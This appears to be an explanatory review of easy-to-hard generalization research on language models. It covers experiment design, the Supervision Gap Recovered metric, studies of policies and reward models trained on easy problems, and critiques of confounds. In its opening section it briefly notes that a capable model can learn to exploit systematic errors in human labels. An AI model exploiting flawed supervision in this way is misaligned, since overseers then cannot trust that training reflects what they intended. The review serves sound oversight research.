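# Confounds in easy-to-hard generalization experiments

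## What an easy-to-hard experiment measures

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a language model performs on hard problems when the only examples of the task it has seen, in training or in its prompt, are easy ones. AI safety researchers study it because people can reliably label easy problems but not the hardest ones. If what a model learns from easy problems carries over to hard ones, developers could train it for work that nobody can check. Otherwise, that work needs another source of supervision.

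Developers need labels to adapt a pretrained model, which has so far only learned to predict text from a very large corpus. They show it answers that people wrote or reward the answers that people rated highly, and both methods need someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists three problems with labels as tasks approach the frontier of human knowledge: they get noisy because experts disagree, they contain systematic errors that a capable model can learn to exploit, and they get expensive because they take specialists' time or real experiments. Some of these problems have already appeared. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites specialised physics problems that PhD holders and PhD students get wrong as much as 40% of the time.

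This difficulty is generally called scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot whose designers can only occasionally check its work against their real objective and must otherwise rely on an approximation that is easier to evaluate. Easy-to-hard generalization is one proposed solution, in which people supervise the model only where the labels are trustworthy and rely on it to generalize to other cases. The blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes training a model on questions people can answer in the hope that it will also tell the truth about questions they can't.

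Researchers can't test that hope directly in the cases that matter most because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out, nobody can measure generalization to a task on which nobody can evaluate performance. Instead, they take hard problems whose answers they know, keep those answers out of the easy-trained model's training, and use them only to score the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup as a labelled easy set, an unlabelled hard set, and a held-out set of true labels that would not exist in real use. The "hard" problems are therefore hard for some people or some models, but someone has already solved each of them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions.

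### The design, step by step

The experimenter first chooses a measure of difficulty. Hase and colleagues use six human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the cognitive skill required (on a scale from remembering to evaluating), the number of words in the question, the number of characters in the answer, and the number of reasoning steps in a solution. Chess puzzles already have a human measure, an Elo rating that goes up when players fail the puzzle and down when they solve it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses that rating for chess. For language tasks, which have no such rating, it defines difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently gets the item right.

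Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rely on models alone. They collect the right and wrong answers of thousands of language models from a public leaderboard and fit them with item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. In the version they use, each model has one number for its ability and each item one number for its difficulty, and

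P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If the model's ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to about 73%. The fitting procedure estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so an item counts as hard when even high-ability models tend to get it wrong.

The next step is to divide the problems by difficulty. In ARC, a set of American school science questions, Hase and colleagues treat grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard, leaving out the grades between. In GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, they count problems with two or three reasoning steps as easy and those with six or more as hard. For word counts and other continuous measures, they cut at the 30th and 70th percentiles. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, use MATH, a collection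 of competition problems that its creators sorted into five levels. They use all five levels, treating 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. Instead of making a two-way split, Kordi and colleagues sort each benchmark into ten equal bins, so that they can train on any one and test on the others.

The experimenter then makes two versions of the same pretrained model. The easy arm gets easy examples and the hard arm gets the same number of hard examples, all with correct labels. The numbers must match because a model given more examples will often do better whatever their difficulty. Matching them is difficult because hard labelled examples are scarce and the test needs some of them too. One dataset used by Hase and colleagues, a selection of science, mathematics and computing questions from the MMLU benchmark, had only 603 college-level questions. They therefore used 160 training examples per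 arm whenever they trained weights, and repeated each experiment with five random draws of training data.

The experiment then tests both arms on the same hard items, which neither arm was trained on. A test of mixed difficulty would not isolate performance on hard items, because an easy arm could get a good average score from the easy items alone.

Interpreting these two scores requires a third, the floor, which is the same model's score on the hard items with no task supervision. If the easy arm gets 48% of the hard items right, that is impressive when the floor is near zero but not when it is 47%. Researchers usually measure the floor with a zero-shot prompt, which contains the question and no worked examples. For multiple-choice questions, Hase and colleagues take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. For GSM8K, which has no answer options, they prompt the model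 to reason step by step.

The hard arm provides the ceiling, though some experimenters instead use a model trained on data of all difficulties, as Sun and colleagues do with their fully fine-tuned model. That model also trains on more examples than the easy arm unless the experimenter subsamples its training data.

### Supervision Gap Recovered

Hase and colleagues introduced a single number for the outcome, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

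SGR = (easy arm − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three scores come from the hard test items. If the floor is 40%, the easy arm 48% and the ceiling 50%, hard supervision raises the score by ten points and easy supervision by eight, so the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. This measures the value of easy labels relative to hard ones, not the model's competence, since the easy-trained model still gets more than half of the hard items wrong.

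An SGR of 100% means that easy supervision improved the score as much as hard supervision did, and 0% means that the easy arm did no better than the untrained model. SGR can also fall outside this range. With the same floor and ceiling, an easy arm at 52% gives an SGR of 120%, and one at 38% gives −20%, which would mean that training on easy items lowered the score. Because SGR is a ratio of differences, it depends on the two reference scores as much as on the easy arm's score.

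### Ways of supervising, and what supervision can add

"Training" covers several quite different operations in this literature.

- In-context learning puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. Hase and colleagues use eight or ten examples.
- A linear probe also leaves the model alone. The experimenter runs the question through it once with each possible answer attached, reads off a vector z of internal activations, and scores the answer as wᵀz. Only the weights w are learned, and the highest-scoring answer is the prediction.
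- Fine-tuning changes the model, either throughout or through a small set of added weights, as in the method QLoRA.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Ten examples in a prompt are too few to teach college physics, so if they raise a model's score on the subject, the physics was very probably in the model already and the examples helped bring it out. This is called elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it has rather than teaching it something new. Burns and colleagues base their case for optimism on elicitation, because a supervisor who only has to elicit a model's knowledge doesn't need to have all of that knowledge. Hase and colleagues also interpret their own experiments as elicitation and do not claim to have taught their models entirely new skills.

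Canavan and colleagues train a probe on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then use it to tell right from wrong solutions to GSM8K word problems. This is about as pure a case of easy-to-hard generalization as one could design, because no one can learn to solve word problems by comparing two numbers. If the probe works, it is because it has found a direction in the model's activations that tracks truth in general.

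Because of this distinction, a high SGR is evidence only that easy labels can elicit an ability the model acquired in pretraining. A benchmark of familiar school subjects may provide little evidence about whether easy labels can build an ability the model lacks. Elicitation also complicates the floor, because it can be done without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. A zero-shot prompt is therefore only the simplest version of "no supervision".

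### Answering and judging

The models tested so far answer questions, and researchers call such a model the policy, or generator. Researchers can also train a reward model, or evaluator, to score another model's answers. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. A process reward model scores each step, so it needs step labels. These come from human annotators or from estimates of how often solutions continued from that step reach the correct answer.

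Sun and colleagues build their design around a reward model because they expect judging to be easier than answering, much as a person may be able to follow a proof without being able to find it. They train a process reward model on easy problems and use it to score attempted solutions to hard ones. They judge it mainly by how much it helps a policy, and less by its accuracy on individual steps. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes many solutions and the one with the highest reward score becomes the answer. Weighted voting adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The reward model can also provide the reward for reinforcement learning on hard problems, where final answers cannot be checked automatically because the experiment withholds the answer key.

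Skill at answering and skill at judging may transfer from easy to hard problems to different degrees. One study can therefore find that policies trained on easy problems do poorly on hard ones, while another finds that reward models trained on easy problems do well, and both can be right. To apply SGR to a reward model, the experimenter must first choose whether to score the model's own judgments or the answers of a policy that uses it.

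### How the design differs from weak-to-strong generalization

The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues start from the same worry, but use a small model to stand in for the fallible human. The researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, which it does with some mistakes. They then fine-tune a much larger model on those labels and compare it with a copy fine-tuned on the correct ones. The larger model is trained on hard items whose labels are often wrong, whereas the model in an easy-to-hard experiment is trained only on easier items, and the experimenter tries to make sure that every label is right.

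A weak-to-strong student may learn to imitate its supervisor's errors, while a model trained on easy items has few errors to imitate but may learn something that holds only for easy items. Burns and colleagues, who also ran easy-to-hard experiments, describe easy-to-hard generalization as a problem of covariate shift, a change in the inputs between training and test. They describe weak-to-strong generalization as mainly a problem of noisy labels and a shift in the concept the labels convey. They leave open which more closely resembles the future situation.

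The two lines of work also use metrics that are easy to confuse. Weak-to-strong studies report the performance gap recovered (PGR), which has the same form as SGR but uses the weak supervisor's own score in place of the floor. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 30% on the hard items from the earlier example. A strong model that scores 48%, under a ceiling of 50%, then has a PGR of 18/20, or 90%, while its SGR is 80%. The two figures differ only because they use different baselines. Hase and colleagues chose the unsupervised strong model as the baseline because it may well outperform a supervised weaker model.

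### What counts as a confound

An easy-to-hard experiment is a controlled comparison, so its result can be attributed to the difficulty of the supervision only if the conditions differ in no other way that matters. A confound is any other difference between the conditions that could produce the observed result. To limit confounds, Burns and colleagues use the same number of training items, fully correct labels and the same test set for every difficulty cut-off in one of their experiments. But harder questions tend to differ from easier ones in other ways too, and the experimenter did not control the model's earlier training.

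Four kinds of confound account for much of the disagreement in this field. The hard test items, their answers or close equivalents may have been in the model's pretraining data (contamination), so that a good score reflects memory. Hard items may also require answers of a different format or length from easy ones, so that an arm gains or loses points for how it formats its answers or how long they are. The hard split may consist of items that are not hard for the model, or are hard for reasons unrelated to supervision, so that the result depends on how the experimenter picked them. Finally, the baselines may be weaker than they could have been, which makes the same easy-arm score appear to close a larger share of the gap.

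## The case that easy supervision is nearly enough

Some researchers argue that labels on easy problems are almost as useful as labels on hard ones. They think a pretrained model already knows most of what it needs for hard problems in familiar subjects, and its developers only have to get it to use that knowledge. Hase and colleagues make this case for models that answer questions. Sun and colleagues accept that skill at answering transfers imperfectly from easy problems to hard ones, but argue that skill at judging answers transfers well enough to make up for it. Both groups published in 2024 and used models released in 2023, which are much weaker than today's.

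### Answering hard questions after easy examples

Hase and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-70b, an open 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They repeated some of them on its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, on a version that Meta had trained further on human feedback, and on two other open models, Qwen-72b and Mixtral-8x7b. Besides ARC and GSM8K, they used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. They also took 1,746 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science, and counted the high-school questions as easy and the college questions as hard.

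They also added a model-based measure of difficulty to the six human ones. They trained several models of about 7 billion parameters on progressively larger sets of examples and averaged the probability that these models assigned to each question's correct answer. A lower average means a harder question. Here the small models stand in for people, and the large model has to solve questions that are hard for the small models.

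The seven measures often disagree about which questions are hard, but on almost all of them Llama-2-70b got fewer questions right as difficulty rose. The disagreement makes the main result more convincing, because a peculiarity of one measure is unlikely to affect the others in the same way.

With eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b gave these results on hard items:

| Benchmark | Measure of difficulty | SGR |
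|---|---|---|
| ARC | Cognitive skill required | 100% |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% |
| ARC | School grade | 96% |
| MMLU science | High school or college | 97% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% |

These are point estimates, and some have very wide confidence intervals. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples did essentially as well as hard ones. The two lower figures come from multi-step reasoning tasks, where easy examples still provided most of the benefit.

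One GSM8K problem illustrates the transfer from easy to hard problems. A man hires a driver to take him to work and back, 30 miles each way, five days a week for 50 weeks. He pays $2 a mile plus a bonus of $150 a month, and the task is to find his total cost for the year. The example problems in Llama-2-70b's prompt had only two or three steps, but the model correctly calculated 250 days of travel at $120 a day, or $30,000, and added $1,800 in bonuses for a total of $31,800.

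Hase and colleagues point out that the SGR for GSM8K rises to 98% when the test includes problems of all difficulties. This is weaker evidence for their view, because easy examples helped more than hard ones on the easy and medium problems in that test, which offset their disadvantage on the hard problems.

The results did not depend much on the method of supervision. With QLoRA, the SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, though it was lower on GSM8K. The results also did not depend much on model size. On MMLU, the SGR was close to 100% for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Easy labels showed no sign of becoming less useful over this tenfold range of sizes. Such a decline would make oversight harder just as models became more capable.

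Hase and colleagues also widened the gap in difficulty by keeping the college science test and replacing the high-school examples in the prompt with much easier ones from ARC. The SGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones, so even 3rd-grade examples gave more than half the benefit of college-level ones. The gap from 3rd grade to college is larger than the gap from 3rd grade to 12th grade that Burns and colleagues had asked researchers to test.

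The main qualification, from the same experiment, is that transfer may weaken once the gap in difficulty is large enough. It is hard to say how much of the decline is due to difficulty. High-school examples from MMLU itself gave an SGR of 97%, but moving from those to 8th-grade examples also changes the dataset. Only the drop from 74% to 57% is between questions from the same source.

### When easy labels are the better purchase

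The comparisons so far give both arms the same number of correct labels. Real developers would pay more for hard labels and get more mistakes in them, so easy labels could be the better choice even with an SGR below 100%.

Hase and colleagues tested both possibilities with linear probes. They first assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so 20 hard examples cost the same as 40 easy ones, and trained probes on 10 to 320 examples. At equal cost, the probe trained on easy examples did better on hard items more often than not. They then used the same number of easy and hard examples but mislabelled twice as large a share of the hard ones. On MMLU, the probe trained on easy examples did better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

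The assumption of twice as many errors is reasonable. Hase and colleagues cite an estimate that experts answer 89.8% of MMLU questions correctly, but at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their error rate is therefore about 10% on MMLU and at least 28% on GPQA.

### Elicitation as the explanation

Hase and colleagues explain these results by elicitation, which they claim is largely independent of difficulty. They suggest that solved examples may lead the model to answer according to an internal representation of whether a statement is true. If so, the difficulty of the examples should hardly matter, because correct answers about magnets and quantum mechanics are both true statements.

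This would also explain why earlier studies were less encouraging. Hase and colleagues cite one in which BERT, a small language model from 2018, did worse on commonsense reasoning after training on easy items than on hard ones. They attribute the difference to models like Llama-2-70b having learned much more in pretraining, which leaves more for the examples to elicit.

They also cite a study in which GPT-3 did better on StrategyQA and GSM8K with complex examples in its prompt than with simple ones. Their own SGR figures are lowest on those two benchmarks, so the findings are compatible. The GPT-3 study tested whether hard examples are better, while SGR measures how much of the benefit of hard examples easy ones provide.

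Hase and colleagues reject the obvious alternative explanation, that the examples only show the model how to format its answers, because of a control that used trivial examples in the right format. Their own explanation doesn't fit all of their data either. If elicitation were completely independent of difficulty, 3rd-grade questions would have worked as well as 8th-grade ones on the college test, but they didn't.

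Experiments without human labels support elicitation more directly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, models trained on their own labels did as well as models trained on correct labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Alpaca, where the labels concern the quality of an assistant's responses, they did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels. Canavan and colleagues specify that the match with correct labels holds for small training sets.

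The same researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained on the human labels Anthropic uses in production. It did better on chat and safety, but worse on mathematics and code.

These results are good evidence that a capable model may need little new information from its supervisor. They are weaker evidence about easy labels in particular, because a model that can do as well with no human labels doesn't need easy ones.

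### Judging hard answers after easy training

Sun and colleagues study competition mathematics, where eight or ten examples are less likely to be enough. They use the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a family of open models built by further pretraining Code Llama on mathematical material. The models receive problems with worked solutions from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, but only the questions from levels 4 and 5. They are tested on a standard selection of 500 MATH problems from all five levels.

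Most of the supervision in this experiment simulates human supervision. The worked solutions come from the collections PRM800K, written by GPT-4, and MetaMath, written by ChatGPT. People marked the individual steps of the PRM800K solutions as right or wrong, while an automatic method called Math-Shepherd labeled the steps in MetaMath.

Policies lost little accuracy when Sun and colleagues fine-tuned them on easy problems alone. The 34-billion-parameter model trained on MetaMath solutions lost the most, scoring 35.4% on the test after training on all five levels and 32.2% after training on levels 1 to 3. The smaller model scored 31.4% and 30.0%. With PRM800K solutions, both sizes lost 0.8 percentage points. When the smaller model wrote 256 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, the version trained on easy MetaMath problems scored 42.4%, slightly higher than the 41.6% for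 the version trained on all levels.

The test includes easy problems, so these averages probably understate the loss on hard ones. But training on all five levels also means training on more problems, which could account for part of the difference. The gap is larger with the MetaMath solutions, which Sun and colleagues consider the better of the two collections. They suggest that a model may learn little more than the format of an answer from poor solutions, but learns how to solve problems from good ones. If so, hard examples may be worth more when the supervision is good.

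The central claim concerns reward models, which Sun and colleagues also trained on easy problems and used for weighted voting on a policy's solutions. Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, which counts every solution equally, and its advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5 than on levels 1 to 3. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the whole test. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could also improve the 34-billion-parameter policy's answers, which is relevant to oversight because the evaluator is weaker than the model it evaluates.

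Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do. The larger gains on hard problems are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the policy initially got more of those problems wrong and so had more room to improve. They also compare against majority voting rather than a reward model trained on hard problems, so their results show that an evaluator trained on easy problems is useful, but not how close it comes to one trained on hard problems.

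### Why judging might transfer better than answering

The expectation that judging is easier than answering has a formal version in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). A reward model r is a verifier for a task if, for every problem x, every correct response y⁺ and every incorrect response y⁻,

r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) + δ,

where δ is some positive margin. A model can satisfy this condition without being able to produce a correct response. The paper's experiments use Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one in a large network can take an enormous amount of search.

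A process reward model has a further advantage because it scores one step at a time. A solution to a level 5 problem may be longer and more ingenious than a solution to a level 2 problem, but many of its steps are the same kind of algebra. The reward model also only has to detect errors in the steps the policy chooses.

A reward model can also be useful without being very accurate. Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions to a hard problem, of which 30 reach the correct answer and 35 agree on the same wrong one. Majority voting picks the wrong answer. If the reward model gives the correct solutions an average score of 0.6 and those 35 wrong ones 0.5, weighted voting, which adds up the scores for each answer, picks the correct answer by 18 to 17.5. A small difference in average scores is enough here, whereas a policy that writes a single solution can fail because of one mistake.

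None of this guarantees that a judge trained on easy problems will be good at judging hard ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* is about a kind of reward model that generalizes badly, which derives its scores from a language model's own output probabilities. Sun and colleagues use a kind that generalizes better, which has a separate output for the score.

### Reinforcement learning from easy rewards

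Sun and colleagues next used their reward models to train policies, rather than only to choose among the policies' answers. They started from a 7-billion-parameter policy fine-tuned on the easy PRM800K problems and trained it further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They varied the PPO training problems and the source of the rewards.

| Practice problems | Source of reward | Correct, levels 4–5 | Correct, all levels |
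|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | None | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Levels 1–3 | Answer key | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| Levels 4–5 | Answer key | 9.2% | 21.0% |
| All levels | Answer key | 10.7% | 25.6% |
| All levels | Easy-trained reward model, with answer key for levels 1–3 only | 14.9% | 29.4% |

Training the policy on hard problems with known answers made it worse at hard problems, while training it on easy ones made it better. The best result came from training it on all the problems, using a reward model trained on easy problems to score its solutions. The differences on levels 4 and 5 each amount to only a few test problems.

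The pattern was similar with MetaMath solutions. PPO with the reward model trained on easy problems reached 34.0% on the whole test. The best earlier reinforcement learning result that Sun and colleagues cite was 33.0%, with supervision from all five levels.

SGR does not work for results like these. If the starting policy is the floor, the SGR for the answer-key runs is (14.1 − 12.2) / (9.2 − 12.2), or about −63%, even though the easy arm beat the hard arm. Sun and colleagues did not report SGR because models trained only on easy problems sometimes did better than models trained on all the problems.

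The easy-trained reward model was not always reliable on hard problems. Sun and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse solutions. With MetaMath solutions and easy practice problems, the policy scored 16.0% on levels 4 and 5. Its score fell to 10.7% when they added hard practice problems, where they had only the reward model to rank solutions.

They also repeated the reranking experiment on code, using APPS, a collection of programming problems divided into introductory, interview and competition tiers. They trained Code Llama models and outcome reward models on introductory problems only. With one attempt per problem, the 34-billion-parameter policy wrote fully correct programs for 6.0% of interview problems and 1% of competition problems. When the reward model chose among 16 programs from that policy, the rates rose to 10.7% and 3%. A policy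 trained on all three tiers scored 5.0% and 2% with one attempt, so the easy-trained system did better, but it also had 16 attempts and a reward model to choose among them.

Sun and colleagues report how often at least one of the 16 programs was correct, which is the highest score any judge could achieve by choosing among them. This was 44% for introductory problems, 18.3% for interview problems and 8% for competition problems. The reward model chose a correct program for 30%, 10.7% and 3%, so it achieved about two-thirds of the possible score on introductory problems and three-eighths on competition problems. Choosing is also more difficult on harder problems because fewer of the attempts are correct, but these figures suggest that the reward model's skill transferred only in part.

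### Evidence from newer models

Later work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the policy's answers, helps explain why hard practice problems can do harm. The policy improves by repeating what earned a reward, so it learns little from problems it almost never solves. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a problem as hard for a policy when the share of correct answers among k attempts is at most some small number ε. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and gets eight attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once. Penalizing all the failures doesn't fix this and can make the policy worse.

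This supports training on easier problems as a practical choice. It gives weaker support to the claim that easy labels contain nearly everything that hard ones do, since models trained on hard problems may do badly only because the training method can't use the labels. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) gives some evidence of this. Its method reformulates hard problems as simpler variants so that the model earns some rewards. Up to 18.9% of the hard training problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. Easier versions of a problem can thus help a model solve the hard version, but the method still relies on rewards for correct answers to those problems.

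The most striking recent result comes from Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, who study on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model provides feedback on every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. The feedback on a token is

log P(teacher) − log P(student),

where each P is the probability that the model gives to that token at that point. If the teacher gives it a probability of 0.8 and the student 0.4, the feedback is log 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are the other way round, the feedback is −0.69 and training makes it less likely.

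Li and colleagues formed three sets of 25,000 mathematics problems each: problems the teacher model had solved in all four attempts, problems it had never solved, and a random selection. They trained student models on each set and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, including recent American competitions and olympiad problems. The three sets led to almost identical final scores for every pairing of teacher and student.

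They then compared more extreme sets of about 8,000 problems each. One set contained grade-school problems from GSM8K, and the other contained the hardest problems from DeepMath, with difficulty scores above 8 on a scale that goes up to 9. The students' final averages differed by less than two points. Each set produced more than 80% of the improvement that students got from a broad mixture of problems, though generally not all of it.

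Choosing training problems by how often the student had solved them also made little difference. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 52.1% when it trained only on problems it had failed in all four attempts, 52.2% when it trained only on problems it had solved every time, and 52.4% with no selection.

Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than the answers to particular problems, so the difficulty of those problems matters little. This resembles the elicitation hypothesis, applied to newer models and a jump from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. However, the supervision comes from a teacher that is already good at hard mathematics, in several cases because its developers had trained it on mathematical problems with reinforcement learning. Its feedback on an easy problem can therefore convey skills that a person's label for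 the same problem would not. In some experiments, students improved at mathematics even when they practised only on instruction-following prompts, which suggests that the teacher matters much more than the problems. Developers who want a model to do work that nobody can check would not have such a teacher.

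## The case that transfer has been overestimated

Critics of these results make two arguments. Kordi and colleagues argue that training at one level of difficulty mostly helps with problems of similar difficulty, so studies that compare neighbouring levels overestimate how far the benefit extends. Canavan and colleagues argue that easy-to-hard methods look reliable because researchers test them on unusually convenient data. Either argument could be right without the other, because a method might work on much harder problems but fail on messier data, or vice versa.

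### Transfer that fades with the difficulty gap

Splitting a benchmark into an easy half and a hard half can show that learning transfers across one boundary, but not how far it transfers. Kordi and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) therefore wanted a finer scale. They used the Rasch model, a version of item response theory that gives each language model one ability and each item one difficulty. A language model with an ability of 0 has a chance of 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%, of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 2. When every language model has answered every item, the fitted difficulties rank the items in the same order as the number of language models that failed each one.

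Kordi and colleagues also tried versions that allow for lucky guesses, or for questions that separate strong language models from weak ones more sharply. They rejected these because the results were implausible. For example, one version placed questions that no language model could answer near the middle of the scale. The simpler version gave a ranking that hardly changed when they refitted it with a random quarter of the language models. Two newer Qwen3 models that were not used in the fit also got fewer questions right as the estimated difficulty rose.

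The leaderboard data covered six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Items | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks chosen to be hard for language models | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics, level 5 only | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
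| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 |

Kordi and colleagues numbered the ten bins of each benchmark from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). They used seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, four from Qwen2.5 and three from Llama 3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each bin, tested it on the other nine, and subtracted the original model's zero-shot score from the copy's score on each.

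Gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test bins grew, and at large gaps fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on neighbouring bins after training on the easiest one, but its results worsened quickly from bin 5 upwards. Hard training data had the same limitation. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered scores on easy questions.

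The pattern was clearer in some experiments than in others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well across difficulty levels, while the Llama models showed no transfer for most bins. On ARC, fine-tuning made almost no difference whichever bin the model trained on, so those results are weak evidence that transfer fades. Kordi and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from the data and not from the model, because it appears in both families and at all sizes. The difference between Qwen and Llama on GSM8K doesn't fit this conclusion well.

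Some bins were also very small. MMLU-Pro bins had about 1,200 items each, but MuSR bins had only about 75. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because each bin had fewer than 55 training examples and the models showed no meaningful evidence of learning from them. A weak result on MuSR could also be due to too few training examples.

### Why earlier studies might have overestimated transfer

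Kordi and colleagues give three reasons why their results are less encouraging than earlier ones. The most important is that most earlier studies relied on human measures of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found little or no positive correlation between most of these measures and IRT difficulty. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K.

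One 3rd-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The question is in the hardest bin, and both Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B got it wrong. An 8th-grade question about how a dam can harm a river is in the easiest bin. If such cases are common, a split by school grade puts many questions that are hard for models in the "easy" training set and many that are easy for models in the "hard" test set. A model trained on the easy set then has to generalize across a smaller difficulty gap than the grade labels suggest.

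This is a good explanation of how both sets of results could be correct, but it doesn't settle which is more relevant to oversight. People will supply the labels, so which items can be labeled depends on what is hard for people. If human and model difficulty really are almost unrelated, people will be able to label many items that are hard for models, and developers won't have to rely on items that are easy for both.

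Their next reason is that ten bins allow much larger gaps than two or three groups. This applies well to Sun and colleagues' experiments, which trained on levels 1 to 3 of MATH and tested on levels that included 4 and 5. It applies less well to Hase and colleagues' college science test, where the prompt examples came from as low as 3rd grade. But transfer was weaker in that experiment too, with an SGR of 57%, and Kordi and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their findings.

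Finally, they argue that six benchmarks reduce the influence of any one dataset's peculiarities. The implied criticism of narrower studies is fair to Sun and colleagues, who tested only mathematics and code. But Hase and colleagues used four benchmarks covering science, arithmetic and general knowledge, so a narrow choice of subjects is unlikely to explain their results.

### Studies that favour matched or hard examples

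Three other studies also suggest that easy examples are not the best choice, but their results differ on what is. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *Easy2Hard-Bench* that models did best when the training and test problems were about equally difficult. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on competition mathematics and on GSM8K, and a small GPT-2 model on chess puzzles. For each dataset, they divided the training problems into seven levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each level. They also trained a model on a random selection of the same size and subtracted its score from those of the other models.

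Models did best on test problems about as difficult as those they were trained on. In chess, training at one level helped across a wider range of difficulty. In both kinds of mathematics, models trained on harder problems did much worse than the model trained on a mixture. Ding and colleagues consider their GSM8K result consistent with that of Hase and colleagues, so this study partly supports both sides, but it does not show that harder training problems generally improve results.

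Ding and colleagues also disagree with Kordi and colleagues about human difficulty. They asked 50 people to say which of two problems was harder, using 100 pairs from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Five people voted on each pair. The majority view generally matched the IRT ranking, most closely on GSM8K. Many participants said they couldn't easily rank the ARC and WinoGrande pairs. Kordi and colleagues point out that Ding and colleagues had selected the language models whose rankings best matched human judgments, which would explain at least some of the agreement.

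Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, favour hard examples, but for a different purpose. They wanted models to be consistent, meaning that a model that can solve a hard problem should also solve an easier version of it. One of their easy questions asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. For N such pairs, their consistency score is

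CS = Σ P(easyᵢ) P(hardᵢ) / Σ P(hardᵢ),

where each P is the model's chance of answering that question correctly. This is the chance that the model gets the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right.

One study fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems and varied the share of hard problems, meaning those with many reasoning steps. Consistency generally rose with that share, though a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did better than hard problems alone. Hard examples in the prompt also produced more consistent answers than easy ones.

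The consistency score can rise without any improvement on hard problems. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering one hard question correctly and a 20% chance on another, and its chances on the easy versions are 90% and 50%. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, divided by 0.8 + 0.2, which is 82%. If training raises the chances on the easy questions to 100% and 60%, the score rises to 92% even though the model is no better at the hard ones. Yang and colleagues' finding is therefore about transfer from hard to easy, and it is compatible with strong transfer from easy to hard.

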